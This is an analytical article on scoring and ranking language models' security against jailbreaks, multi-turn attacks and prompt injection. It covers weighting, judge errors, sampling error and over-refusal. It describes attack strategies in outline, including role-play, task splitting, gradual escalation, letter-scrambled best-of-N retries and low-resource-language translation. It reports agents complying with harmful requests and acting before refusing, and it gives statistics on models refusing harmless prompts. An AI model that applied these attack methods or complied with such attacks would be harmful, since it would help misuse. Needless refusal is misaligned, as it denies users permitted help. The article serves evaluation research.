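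On average, the agents complied with harmful requests from the user in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small was the safest of the 15 at 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro came second at 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash came last at 44.2%. Kimi ranks only 19th of 22 on FrontierBreach, where the attack is hidden in the task, although the two benchmarks tested different sets of models. Inkling 2 Small beats Kimi by about 5 percentage points when the user is the attacker and by 20 on FrontierBreach. Kimi's tendency to refuse harmful requests from its user apparently does much less to stop it from following planted instructions.

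The 15 models were weaker on fraud as a group, with an average compliance rate of 18.9%, compared with 11.6% for cyberattacks. These averages don't show whether weighting fraud more heavily would change the models' ranking, because that depends on how much the gap between the two rates varies from model to model. If every model were 7 points worse on fraud, changing the weights would change their scores but not their ranks.

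Counting a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five runs raised the average failure rate from 15% to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash's rate from 44.2% to 68.3%. M3.1 Flash is the most compliant model by either measure, but its distance from the average grows from 29 points to 40. A publisher who switched to the five-run rate and kept the same weight would therefore penalize it more.

Arena's results also raise a question about what counts as resisting. Agents that began by calling a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. In 29.5% of cases, according to 凤凰网, the agent took an action before refusing. A judge who read only the final answer would miss those actions, and two models with equally good final answers might have taken different actions before giving them.

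Arena calls the results a preview. They exclude closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next. No human attacker followed up after a model refused.

### How top-ten tables exaggerate trade-offs

The security vendor Superagent (2025) scored 24 older models on prompt resistance, data protection and factual accuracy, and listed the top ten. Higher scores are better on all three measures. Among those ten, prompt resistance has a rank correlation of −0.17 with data protection and −0.51 with factual accuracy. Grok 4 has the best prompt resistance of the ten (98%) and the worst data protection (42%).

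These correlations probably overstate how much the strengths conflict. A model that does badly on one component can reach the top ten only by doing well on the others, so a table that lists only the top scorers will tend to show a trade-off even if there is none among all 24 models.

Grok 4's different strengths also wouldn't help it much. GPT-4o, which came first overall, scored 94% on prompt resistance and 72% on data protection. In a weighted average of those two components, Grok 4 overtakes GPT-4o only if prompt resistance gets more than 88% of the weight, which few buyers would give it.

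Superagent ranked GPT-4o first and Claude 3.5 Haiku fifth, but GPT-4o had the higher Scale AI risk score for misuse, 47.2 compared with 30.4.

### Over-refusal

Like the Artificial Analysis index, FORTRESS tests for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Each of the 500 adversarial prompts has a harmless partner on a similar topic. For example, one adversarial prompt asks for a modernized version of a famous 1950 robbery, including how the robbers would get past today's security systems, and its partner asks only for an account of the original. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

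Knight and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a risk score of 66.29 and an over-refusal score of 1.4. OpenAI's o1 got 21.69 and 5.2. Lower is better on both, so each model is ahead on one. If over-refusal has weight *v* and risk has weight 1 − *v*, the two tie when

44.6 × (1 − *v*) = 3.8 × *v*,

which gives *v* = 44.6/48.4, or 92%. Below that, o1 ranks ahead. These two models do have different strengths, but their order is safe for almost any weight that somebody might propose.

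The order at the top of the full table is much less stable, and six different models can come first depending on how risk and over-refusal are weighted. Scale AI lists both scores for 26 models from 2025 and earlier, with slightly different figures because its leaderboard adds private prompts. The rank correlation between risk and over-refusal across these models is −0.78, so the models that were safest against misuse tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

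| Weight on over-refusal | Ranked first | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| 18% to 48% | o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| 48% to 67% | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| 67% to 96% | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| 96% to 98% | Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 |
| Above 98% | DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

The boundaries are approximate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3-point lead over o3 on risk is within the combined margin of error, so o3 might belong in first place even with no weight on over-refusal. Despite the negative correlation, 18 of the 26 models can't come first under any positive weights, because at least one other model beats them on both scores. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has lower risk and refuses less than both listed versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

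An ordinary weighted average ranks o3 first in this table when risk gets 52% to 81% of the weight, so that refusals count for more than answers, but not overwhelmingly more. With equal weights, Claude 4 Sonnet ranks first by less than a tenth of a point.

The expected-harm formula gives a way to choose the weight. FORTRESS has one harmless prompt for every adversarial one, but a real service will receive far more harmless requests than attacks, even on sensitive topics. If the ratio is 1,000 to one, then based on Knight and colleagues' figures, o1 would wrongly refuse 38 more of the thousand harmless requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also prevent the equivalent of 0.446 fully harmful answers, if a risk score of 100 means one such answer per attack. So o1 is the better choice if a fully harmful answer is more than about 85 times as bad as a needless refusal (38/0.446). That seems easy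 to accept for chemical weapons but much less obvious for a petty scam. FORTRESS averages over both kinds of harm, with 180 of its 500 adversarial prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons and 188 about criminal and financial activities.

The way Scale AI scores providers' filters could distort the trade-off between harm and refusals. When a filter blocks a prompt, Scale AI records zero harm if the prompt was adversarial and no refusal if it was harmless. A provider whose filter blocked all 1,000 prompts would therefore get a perfect score on both measures without answering any of them. Counting blocked harmless prompts as refusals would fix this, since the user gets no answer whether the filter blocks the prompt or the model refuses it.

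## Errors in the success rates that weights are applied to

Scale AI's treatment of blocked prompts changes a model's score before anyone chooses a weight. The number of tries, the judge's mistakes and the size of the test can also change the score, and all of these errors carry over into a weighted average.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on a threat model. The threat model specifies which responses count as successes, which goals attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under, including how many tries they get.

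They set two conditions for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each rate accurately estimates its own probability. The comparison of a 392-try jailbreak with a one-try jailbreak fails the first condition. It is like judging a drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who didn't, which would be misleading however many patients took part.

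The second condition can fail if requests labeled harmful aren't harmful. One widely cited set of 160 requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. Answering those last two raises the attack success rate recorded for a model, even though it makes the model more helpful and no less safe.

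In an aggregate rating, these conditions apply to comparisons between models' success rates on the same attack type. Rates on different attack types don't have to measure the same thing, because the weights are meant to relate them.

### How more tries can reverse a ranking

The formula for the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, applies to a single goal, where *p* is the chance that one try succeeds. A benchmark averages the result over many goals, so its success rate depends on how *p* varies among them.

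Suppose a tester tries 100 goals on two models. Attacks on Model X succeed half the time for ten of the goals and never for the other 90. Attacks on Model Y have a 2% chance of success on every goal. The table gives the expected share of goals achieved, so lower is safer.

| Tries per goal | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% |
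| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

Y is safer for up to five tries and X is safer from the sixth. Neither model changes, and both columns are correct.

Something similar happened with two real, though older, models. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, sent each model 159 harmful requests 10,000 times each, randomly changing the letters and capitals. Their fitted curves imply that one try succeeds about 14.7% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 5.4% against Llama 3.1 8B. Within 1,000 tries, however, attacks succeeded on 92.6% of the requests against GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% against Llama. The fitted curves cross at about 50 tries. With a different judge, the two models were nearly tied at 1,000 tries, so the reversal depends partly on the judge.

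The curves come from a model that draws each request's chance of success from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. For large *K*, the share of goals that attackers still haven't achieved shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−α). The parameter α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. It was 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.81 for Llama, so making ten times as many tries divides the unachieved share by about 2.3 for GPT-4.1-mini and 6.5 for Llama.

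A publisher can use the beta model to estimate a 1,000-try success rate from fewer tries. Feng and colleagues' estimates from 100 tries per request were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed rate into the simple formula was off by 12.0 points, because that method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never have one. But the beta model fitted well in only nine of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. It also assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure.

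Developers sometimes publish success rates for both individual attempts and persistent attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), individual attempts at indirect injection, cyber misuse and influence operations rarely succeeded against the model, but a persistent automated search could find a successful attack in most scenarios. A rating that used the individual-attempt rate for Beam and the persistent-attack rate for a competitor would be badly unfair to the competitor.

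*The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses a stricter rule that counts a goal as achieved only if every try succeeds, which measures how dependable an attack is. Model X looks worse than Model Y under this rule for any number of tries. The rule suits an attacker who needs the same attack to work every time, but most attackers need only one success.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn success rates estimate different quantities, and that merging them into one robustness curve requires common attacks, judges and sampling rules. Every model in a column should therefore face the same procedure. This still allows an average like Cisco's, which keeps single-turn and multi-turn attacks as separate components.

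*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three models only on the two attack families that all of them faced. On those families, the success rate (confirmed jailbreaks divided by attempts) was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Another family supplied about 50,000 attempts each against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with success rates of 0.17% and 0.04%. Fable 5.1 apparently didn't face that family, so pooling all attempts would have made the other two models look much safer by comparison.

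### Judge errors

Let *p* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one try per goal, the expected measured rate is

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, it correctly identifies 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it identifies 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system therefore looks 14 points safer, and checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem.

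They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two older models. A rule-based judge gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave the same jailbreak 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

False alarms, where a judge counts a failed attack as a success, matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the strongest models on many tests. If the true success rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of successes but counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms. Repeated tries make this worse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that if a judge independently miscounts 1% of failures, it will record a success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 tries at each, even against a model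 that resists every attack.

In the same study, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers reviewed, the model under attack had just translated the request back into English. Changing the judge changed the ranking of the attacks, but the study found no reversal in the overall order of its three models. A very inaccurate judge can still rank models correctly if it makes the same mistakes on all of them.

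A judge whose *t* and *f* are the same for every model can still change an aggregate rating. It multiplies every gap on the attack type it scores by *t* − *f*, which affects the ranking in the same way as reducing that type's weight. In the first example, Model A was 8 points ahead on jailbreaks and 14 behind on injection, so Model B led by 3 points at equal weights. If *t* − *f* is 0.95 for the jailbreak judge and 0.5 for the injection judge, the measured gaps are 7.6 and 7.0 points, and Model A leads by 0.3 points at the same weights.

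The judge's accuracy seems to vary a lot between attack types. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular open-source program that runs many attacks on a model and reports success rates. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. A Grok 4.1 judge labeled the same responses as Garak's own judges, most of which follow fixed rules, so any difference in the success rate came from the judge alone.

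The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The rate of disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97%. To find out which judge was better, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 categories. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, although Garak's judges agreed with it more often than Grok did in four categories. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of a sample of 200.

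Success rates can reportedly vary by up to ±33 points depending on the judge. This appears to be a worst case, because the margin for each category is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a success rate. The margins depended mainly on the type of attack and were similar for all three models, which is less of a problem for ranking models within a category than for combining categories.

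*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and found that a judge's accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. On a balanced sample of responses to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

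The title overstates the result, because people labeled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which judges presumably classify much more accurately. The variation between models is still a serious problem for a leaderboard.

If a publisher knows *t* and *f*, it can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), which gives 50% for both systems in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *t* and *f* from responses that people have also labeled, and publishing an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both those labels and the test.

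The correction can widen a false gap if a publisher estimates the judge's errors on one model and applies them to another. Using the first system's error rates for the second gives a corrected rate of 27%, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this effect on real biology questions, which test knowledge, not security. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it appeared 12.7 points behind in one judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind after a shared correction. A method that used separate labels for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Human labels for every model are expensive, but a publisher that can't afford them should be wary of small gaps.

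### Too few attempts

Success rates would have sampling error even if the judge were perfect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, a test needs 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of recording no successes. At a true rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed.

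A test in which no attack succeeds only puts an upper limit on the true success rate. Zero successes in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, rules out rates above 0.57% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AdvBench has fewer prompts, so the chance with it is 23%. Many differences between top models on a leaderboard may therefore be too small for its tests to detect.

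These figures assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If results within groups of *m* prompts have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 30% of the actual number. Kaur adds that a person who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run only one trial.

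Correlation between repeated runs of the same case could undo the best-supported reversal between FORTRESS and FrontierBreach, since PromptArmor apparently ran each case five times. If that correlation were 0.5, its 210 results per model would carry only as much information as 70 independent results. The margin of error would grow from 4.2 to about 7 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 2.9 to about 5 points for Gemini 4 Argon, and the 5.7-point gap between them would no longer be clear. Comparing the two models case by case would recover some precision if both faced the same cases.

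### How sampling error carries into a weighted score

If the components are independent, the variance of a weighted score is

Var(*S*) = Σ *w*ᵢ² *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of independent attempts of attack type *i*. The weight enters as a square, so doubling it quadruples that component's contribution to the variance. Putting heavy weight on a thinly tested attack type therefore widens the interval around the whole score.

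Suppose a publisher makes 1,000 jailbreak attempts on each of Models A and B from the first example, but only 50 injection attempts on each, because injections take longer to set up. The table shows the lead under three sets of weights, with its 95% margin of error. The last column shows the margin of error if the publisher makes 1,000 injection attempts on each model instead of 50.

| Weight on injection | Leader | Lead in points | Margin, 50 injection attempts | Margin, 1,000 injection attempts |
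|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Model A | 3.6 | ±3.6 | ±1.8 |
| 50% | Model B | 3.0 | ±8.2 | ±2.1 |
| 80% | Model B | 9.6 | ±13.0 | ±2.9 |

With 50 injection attempts, the rating is least precise for the company that runs an email assistant and wants 80% of the weight on injection. Under that company's weights, the top model leads by 9.6 points, which is the largest lead in the table but well within the margin of error.

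For a fixed total number of attempts, the score is most precise when each type's share of them is proportional to *w*ᵢ√(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)). With an 80% weight on injection, injection's share is 83% to 93%, depending on the model. The uneven split doesn't distort the weights as long as the publisher calculates each type's rate separately.

The formula covers only sampling error. If one judge scores every attack type and is too lenient on a particular model, its errors push all of that model's components in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel them. Running more attempts doesn't remove them either. With a million attempts, the two systems in the judge example would still come out at 60% and 46%, with tiny margins of error.

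### Noise and values

With 1,000 attempts of each type, Model A clearly leads at a 20% weight on injection, and Model B clearly leads at 50% and 80%. Each model's rank interval still runs from first to second, and more testing would not narrow it because the disagreement is about how much injection matters. By contrast, a second round of testing might reverse GPT-6.2 Astra's narrow lead over GPT-6.2 Sol on Gray Swan's misuse and reward-hacking tests, but new weights can't.

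A publisher can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by running two calculations. In the first, it keeps the weights fixed, repeatedly resamples the test cases with replacement, and recomputes the ranking each time. In the second, it keeps the data fixed and varies the weights. If a model's rank changes only in the first, the publisher should run more tests. If it changes only in the second, a buyer should look at the ranking under weights that suit its own use. Readers can't tell which of these is needed from a single interval that combines both calculations.

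Neither calculation detects a biased judge. Detecting bias requires human labels. Some disagreements between judges are also about what should count as a success. One judge might count a bomb recipe that wouldn't work as a success because the model was willing to help, while another counts it as a failure because nobody could use it. Labeling more responses won't settle that disagreement until the publisher decides whether it is rating the model's willingness to help or the harm its answers could do.

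## Re-ranking fifteen models under alternative rules

Cisco's May 2026 study of closed models reports separate success rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks on fifteen models, so readers can recompute the ranking under other weights and formulas. Nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI rank ahead of five others whatever the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first unless multi-turn results get more than about 91% of the weight. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite can rank anywhere from first to 12th.

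The crossover weights and re-rankings below are new calculations from Conley and Chang's published rates, not results that Cisco reports. They also cover old models. By August 2026, Cisco had added Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 to its leaderboard, and developers have released stronger models since. A newer table from F5 Labs, which uses different attacks, ranks Grok 4.7 third, so a developer's position in May may be a poor guide to the models it sells now.

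### What Cisco tested

Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. These attacks used five strategies: role-play, misdirection, reframing a refused request, splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces, and gradual escalation. The study counts Grok 4.1 Fast as two models, one with reasoning and one without.

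An even split would give each model about 466 multi-turn attacks in 97 conversations. The published rates fit this. For example, 52 successes in 466 attacks would give Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate of 11.16%. Cisco's leaderboard lists 96 multi-turn topics, so each model probably faced about one conversation per topic, with roughly one attack for each strategy.

The study reports all fifteen multi-turn rates, but some of the single-turn rates below are calculated by subtracting the published difference between the two rates from the multi-turn rate. For Nova Lite, the multi-turn rate is 28.87% and the difference is −34.74 points, so the single-turn rate is 63.61%. The same subtraction gives 64.91% for Nova Micro, which matches the highest single-turn rate in the study.

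Three more single-turn attack success rates can be calculated from Cisco's leaderboard, which averages the single-turn and multi-turn resistance rates. *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* (Shvartsman) lists combined scores from March of 92.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 88.9 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Sonnet 4.5's multi-turn attack success rate is 12.97%, so its single-turn rate is 2 × (100 − 92.2) − 12.97, or about 2.6%. This assumes that the leaderboard and the study use the same test results, which seems to be the case because the same calculation gives the correct rate for Claude Opus 4.5, to within rounding.

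The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026). For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the table gives the range Cisco reports for the whole Claude family.

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% |
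| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19% to 3.64% | 13.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.19% to 3.64% | 13.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
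| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.5, or about 0.7 without Nova 2 Lite, which has the lowest multi-turn rate and one of the higher single-turn rates. In roughly two thirds of the 105 pairs, one model is better on both tests, so no choice of weights can change the pair's order.

The developer alone does not explain the gaps between the columns. OpenAI's range from about 3 points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 22 for GPT-5.4. Cisco suggests that wide gaps tended to occur in models from labs that publicly emphasize capability, and narrow gaps in models from labs that emphasize safety. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) credits the Claude family with the narrowest gaps, but the Claude models' gaps are about 9 to 13 points, wider than those of GPT-5.4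 Mini and Nano.

The two small GPT models do better than GPT-5.4 on multi-turn attacks and worse on single-turn ones. CalypsoAI explained a similar result by saying that small models can't follow an elaborate attack. That might apply here too, but the study doesn't test it.

### Crossover weights

Let *w* be the weight on multi-turn results in a weighted average of single-turn and multi-turn results. Claude Opus 4.5 is 31.86 points better than Nova 2 Lite on single-turn attacks and 3.27 points worse on multi-turn attacks. They tie when 31.86(1 − *w*) = 3.27*w*, which gives *w* = 31.86/35.13, or about 91%. Opus 4.5 is at least as good as the other thirteen models on both tests, so it leads all fifteen at any lower weight.

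The table lists this crossover and four others. The third column shows the weights at which sampling error makes it unclear which of the two models ranks higher, assuming all attempts are independent. The last column shows how many points of single-turn success must count the same as one point of multi-turn success for the two models to tie.

| Change in order | Crossover weight on multi-turn | Order unclear between | Exchange rate at the crossover |
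|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite passes Grok with reasoning | 22% | 17% and 27% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini passes GPT-5.4 | 35% | 27% and 48% | 0.55 |
| Nova Lite passes Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 47% and 54% | 1.02 |
| Nova 2 Lite passes GPT-5.4 | 65% | 59% and 72% | 1.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite passes Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 82% and 100% | 9.7 |

Equal weights fall inside the unclear range for only one pair, Nova Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer who considers a point of multi-turn success about as bad as a point of single-turn success can therefore rank the models within each of the other four pairs with some confidence, although the result for GPT-5.4 Mini only just exceeds the margin.

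Nova 2 Lite rises quickly at high weights. It is tenth with equal weights and stays there until it passes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 at about 65%. It passes Claude Opus 4.6 at 79%, the three other Claude models and the two small GPT models between 84% and 86%, and finally Opus 4.5. Even with no weight on single-turn results, its 3.3-point lead over Opus 4.5 is smaller than the 3.8-point margin of error, so the data don't establish that Nova 2 Lite is the safest model at any weight.

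Amy Chang, one of the study's two authors, comes close to arguing that multi-turn results should get nearly all the weight. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, she says that single-turn scores measure "scenarios that attackers don’t use", because real attackers don't stop when a model first refuses.

This is a good reason to include multi-turn attacks, but it doesn't justify ignoring single-turn ones. An attacker who is willing to hold a long conversation can also send a single prompt. A third of Cisco's single prompts worked against Nova 2 Lite, so an attacker would have little reason to start a conversation with that model. The argument is stronger for a model like GPT-5.4, where multi-turn attacks are nine times as likely to succeed as single-turn ones.

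Cisco's leaderboard gives the two rates equal weight, and modest changes to that split would alter some of its grades. With equal weights, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 score 86.3 and 85.9, just above the 85 needed for Excellent. Both drop to Good if multi-turn results get 56% of the weight. Gemini 3 Pro scores 54.3, which counts as Fair even though nearly three quarters of multi-turn attacks on it succeed. It drops to Poor if multi-turn results get 58% of the weight.

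### Pooling all the attempts

A publisher could instead divide all the successes by all the attempts. Conley and Chang combine results this way within each slice of their data, such as a single strategy, but keep single-turn and multi-turn results apart. If they had pooled the two, multi-turn results would have had a weight of

6,986 / (30,090 + 6,986) = 18.8%.

Multi-turn attacks probably got the smaller share because each one takes several messages.

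Pooling gives Grok with reasoning an attack success rate of 27.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 28.5% and Nova 2 Lite 29.1%, so they rank 10th, 11th and 12th. With equal weights, Nova 2 Lite moves ahead of both, with a rate of 21.0% compared with 33.7% for Grok and 45.7% for Gemini. If Cisco had run about 100 more multi-turn attacks per model with the same success rates, pooling would also have put Nova 2 Lite ahead of Grok.

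The pooled order of these three models is uncertain because Grok leads Nova 2 Lite by only 1.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.5. With equal weights, Nova 2 Lite has a clear lead over Grok of 12.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.9.

### Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite

Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite are a useful test of the formulas because their profiles are almost opposite. Gemini 3 Pro is 45.5 points better on single-turn attacks, and Nova Lite is 44.5 points better on multi-turn attacks. All the rows below use equal weights except the last, which needs none.

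| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | Nova Lite | Looks safer | Gap larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of success rates (lower is safer) | 45.7 | 46.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Geometric mean of success rates (lower is safer) | 36.4 | 42.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes |
| Geometric mean of resistance rates (higher is safer) | 46.7 | 50.9 | Nova Lite | Borderline |
| Worst success rate (lower is safer) | 73.4 | 63.6 | Nova Lite | Yes |

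The second and fourth rules favor different models, each by a gap well outside the margin of error, so more testing would not resolve this disagreement.

The geometric mean of attack success rates is a poor choice for a security rating because, as with Models A and B earlier, it rewards a model for its best result. For Gemini, that result is an 18.10% success rate for single-turn attacks. The geometric mean of resistance rates instead penalizes Gemini for resisting only 26.65% of multi-turn attacks.

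Excluding the geometric mean of success rates, the remaining rules produce either a virtual tie or a lead for Nova Lite. Under a generalized mean of resistance rates, the lead passes from Gemini to Nova Lite when the exponent falls below about 0.89. Slightly limiting how much high resistance rates can offset low ones is therefore enough to put Nova Lite ahead.

This doesn't make Nova Lite a good choice. An attacker who knows which type of attack works better will succeed about 64% of the time against Nova Lite and 73% against Gemini. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is better than Nova Lite on both tests, and it beats Gemini in a weighted average unless multi-turn results get less than about 20% of the weight. A buyer comparing only Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite would do better to look for a third model than to argue about formulas.

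### Rank intervals for all fifteen

The rank intervals below cover three formulas: the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of resistance rates, and the worst result. For the two means, the weight on multi-turn results runs from 25% to 75%. This range is a judgment about what suits a chatbot that faces both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and it excludes buyers who care about only one kind. The last column gives the rank intervals under the arithmetic mean when the weight can be anything from 0% to 100%.

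The table lists models by their average attack success rate with equal weights. Each gap is the distance to the next model down.

| Model | Average | Gap to next model | Gap larger than sampling error? | Rank interval | Rank interval, any weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | about 1 | No | 1 | 1–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.8 | under 1 | No | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 to 8.6 | under 1 | No | 2–6 | 2–7 |
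| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 to 8.5 | 1.4 to 2.1 | No | 2–5 | 2–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.9 | 1.0 | No | 5–7 | 5–8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.9 | 0.2 | No | 2–8 | 3–8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 11.1 | 2.6 | Barely | 3–9 | 4–9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7 | 0.4 | No | 6–10 | 3–10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.1 | 6.9 | Yes | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 21.0 | 12.8 | Yes | 8–10 | 1–12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 33.7 | 12.0 | Yes | 11–12 | 10–13 |
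| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.7 | 0.5 | No | 12–14 | 10–14 |
| Nova Lite | 46.2 | 1.6 | No | 11–14 | 11–14 |
| Nova Micro | 47.9 | 13.3 | Yes | 13–15 | 12–15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 61.2 | | | 13–15 | 13–15 |

The intervals for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cover every single-turn rate in their range. Their order in the table follows *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* (Ortiz, 2026), which reported that Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 took the top three places when Cisco launched its equal-weight leaderboard in March.

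Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first under every rule in the set, but it may not be the safest. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 1.1 points at equal weights, with a margin of error of 2.1, and its leads over Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 are also within the margin. A second round of testing could easily put one of them first. At equal weights, Opus 4.5 is clearly ahead of Opus 4.6 and every model ranked below it.

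GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano have the widest rank intervals when multi-turn results get between 25% and 75% of the weight, although their own scores hardly change. Mini's average rises from 10.2 to 11.5 over that range. The two models change rank because the scores of nearby models change more. GPT-5.4's score, for instance, rises from 8.2 to 19.2. Mini's best rank, second, comes from the worst-result rule, which favors a model with no especially weak result.

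Conley and Chang recommend reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This is a sensible way to find models whose average hides a weakness, but it doesn't identify the models whose rank depends most on the method. It flags eight models, including GPT-5.2, which always ranks between seventh and ninth, and it doesn't flag GPT-5.4 Mini or Nano.

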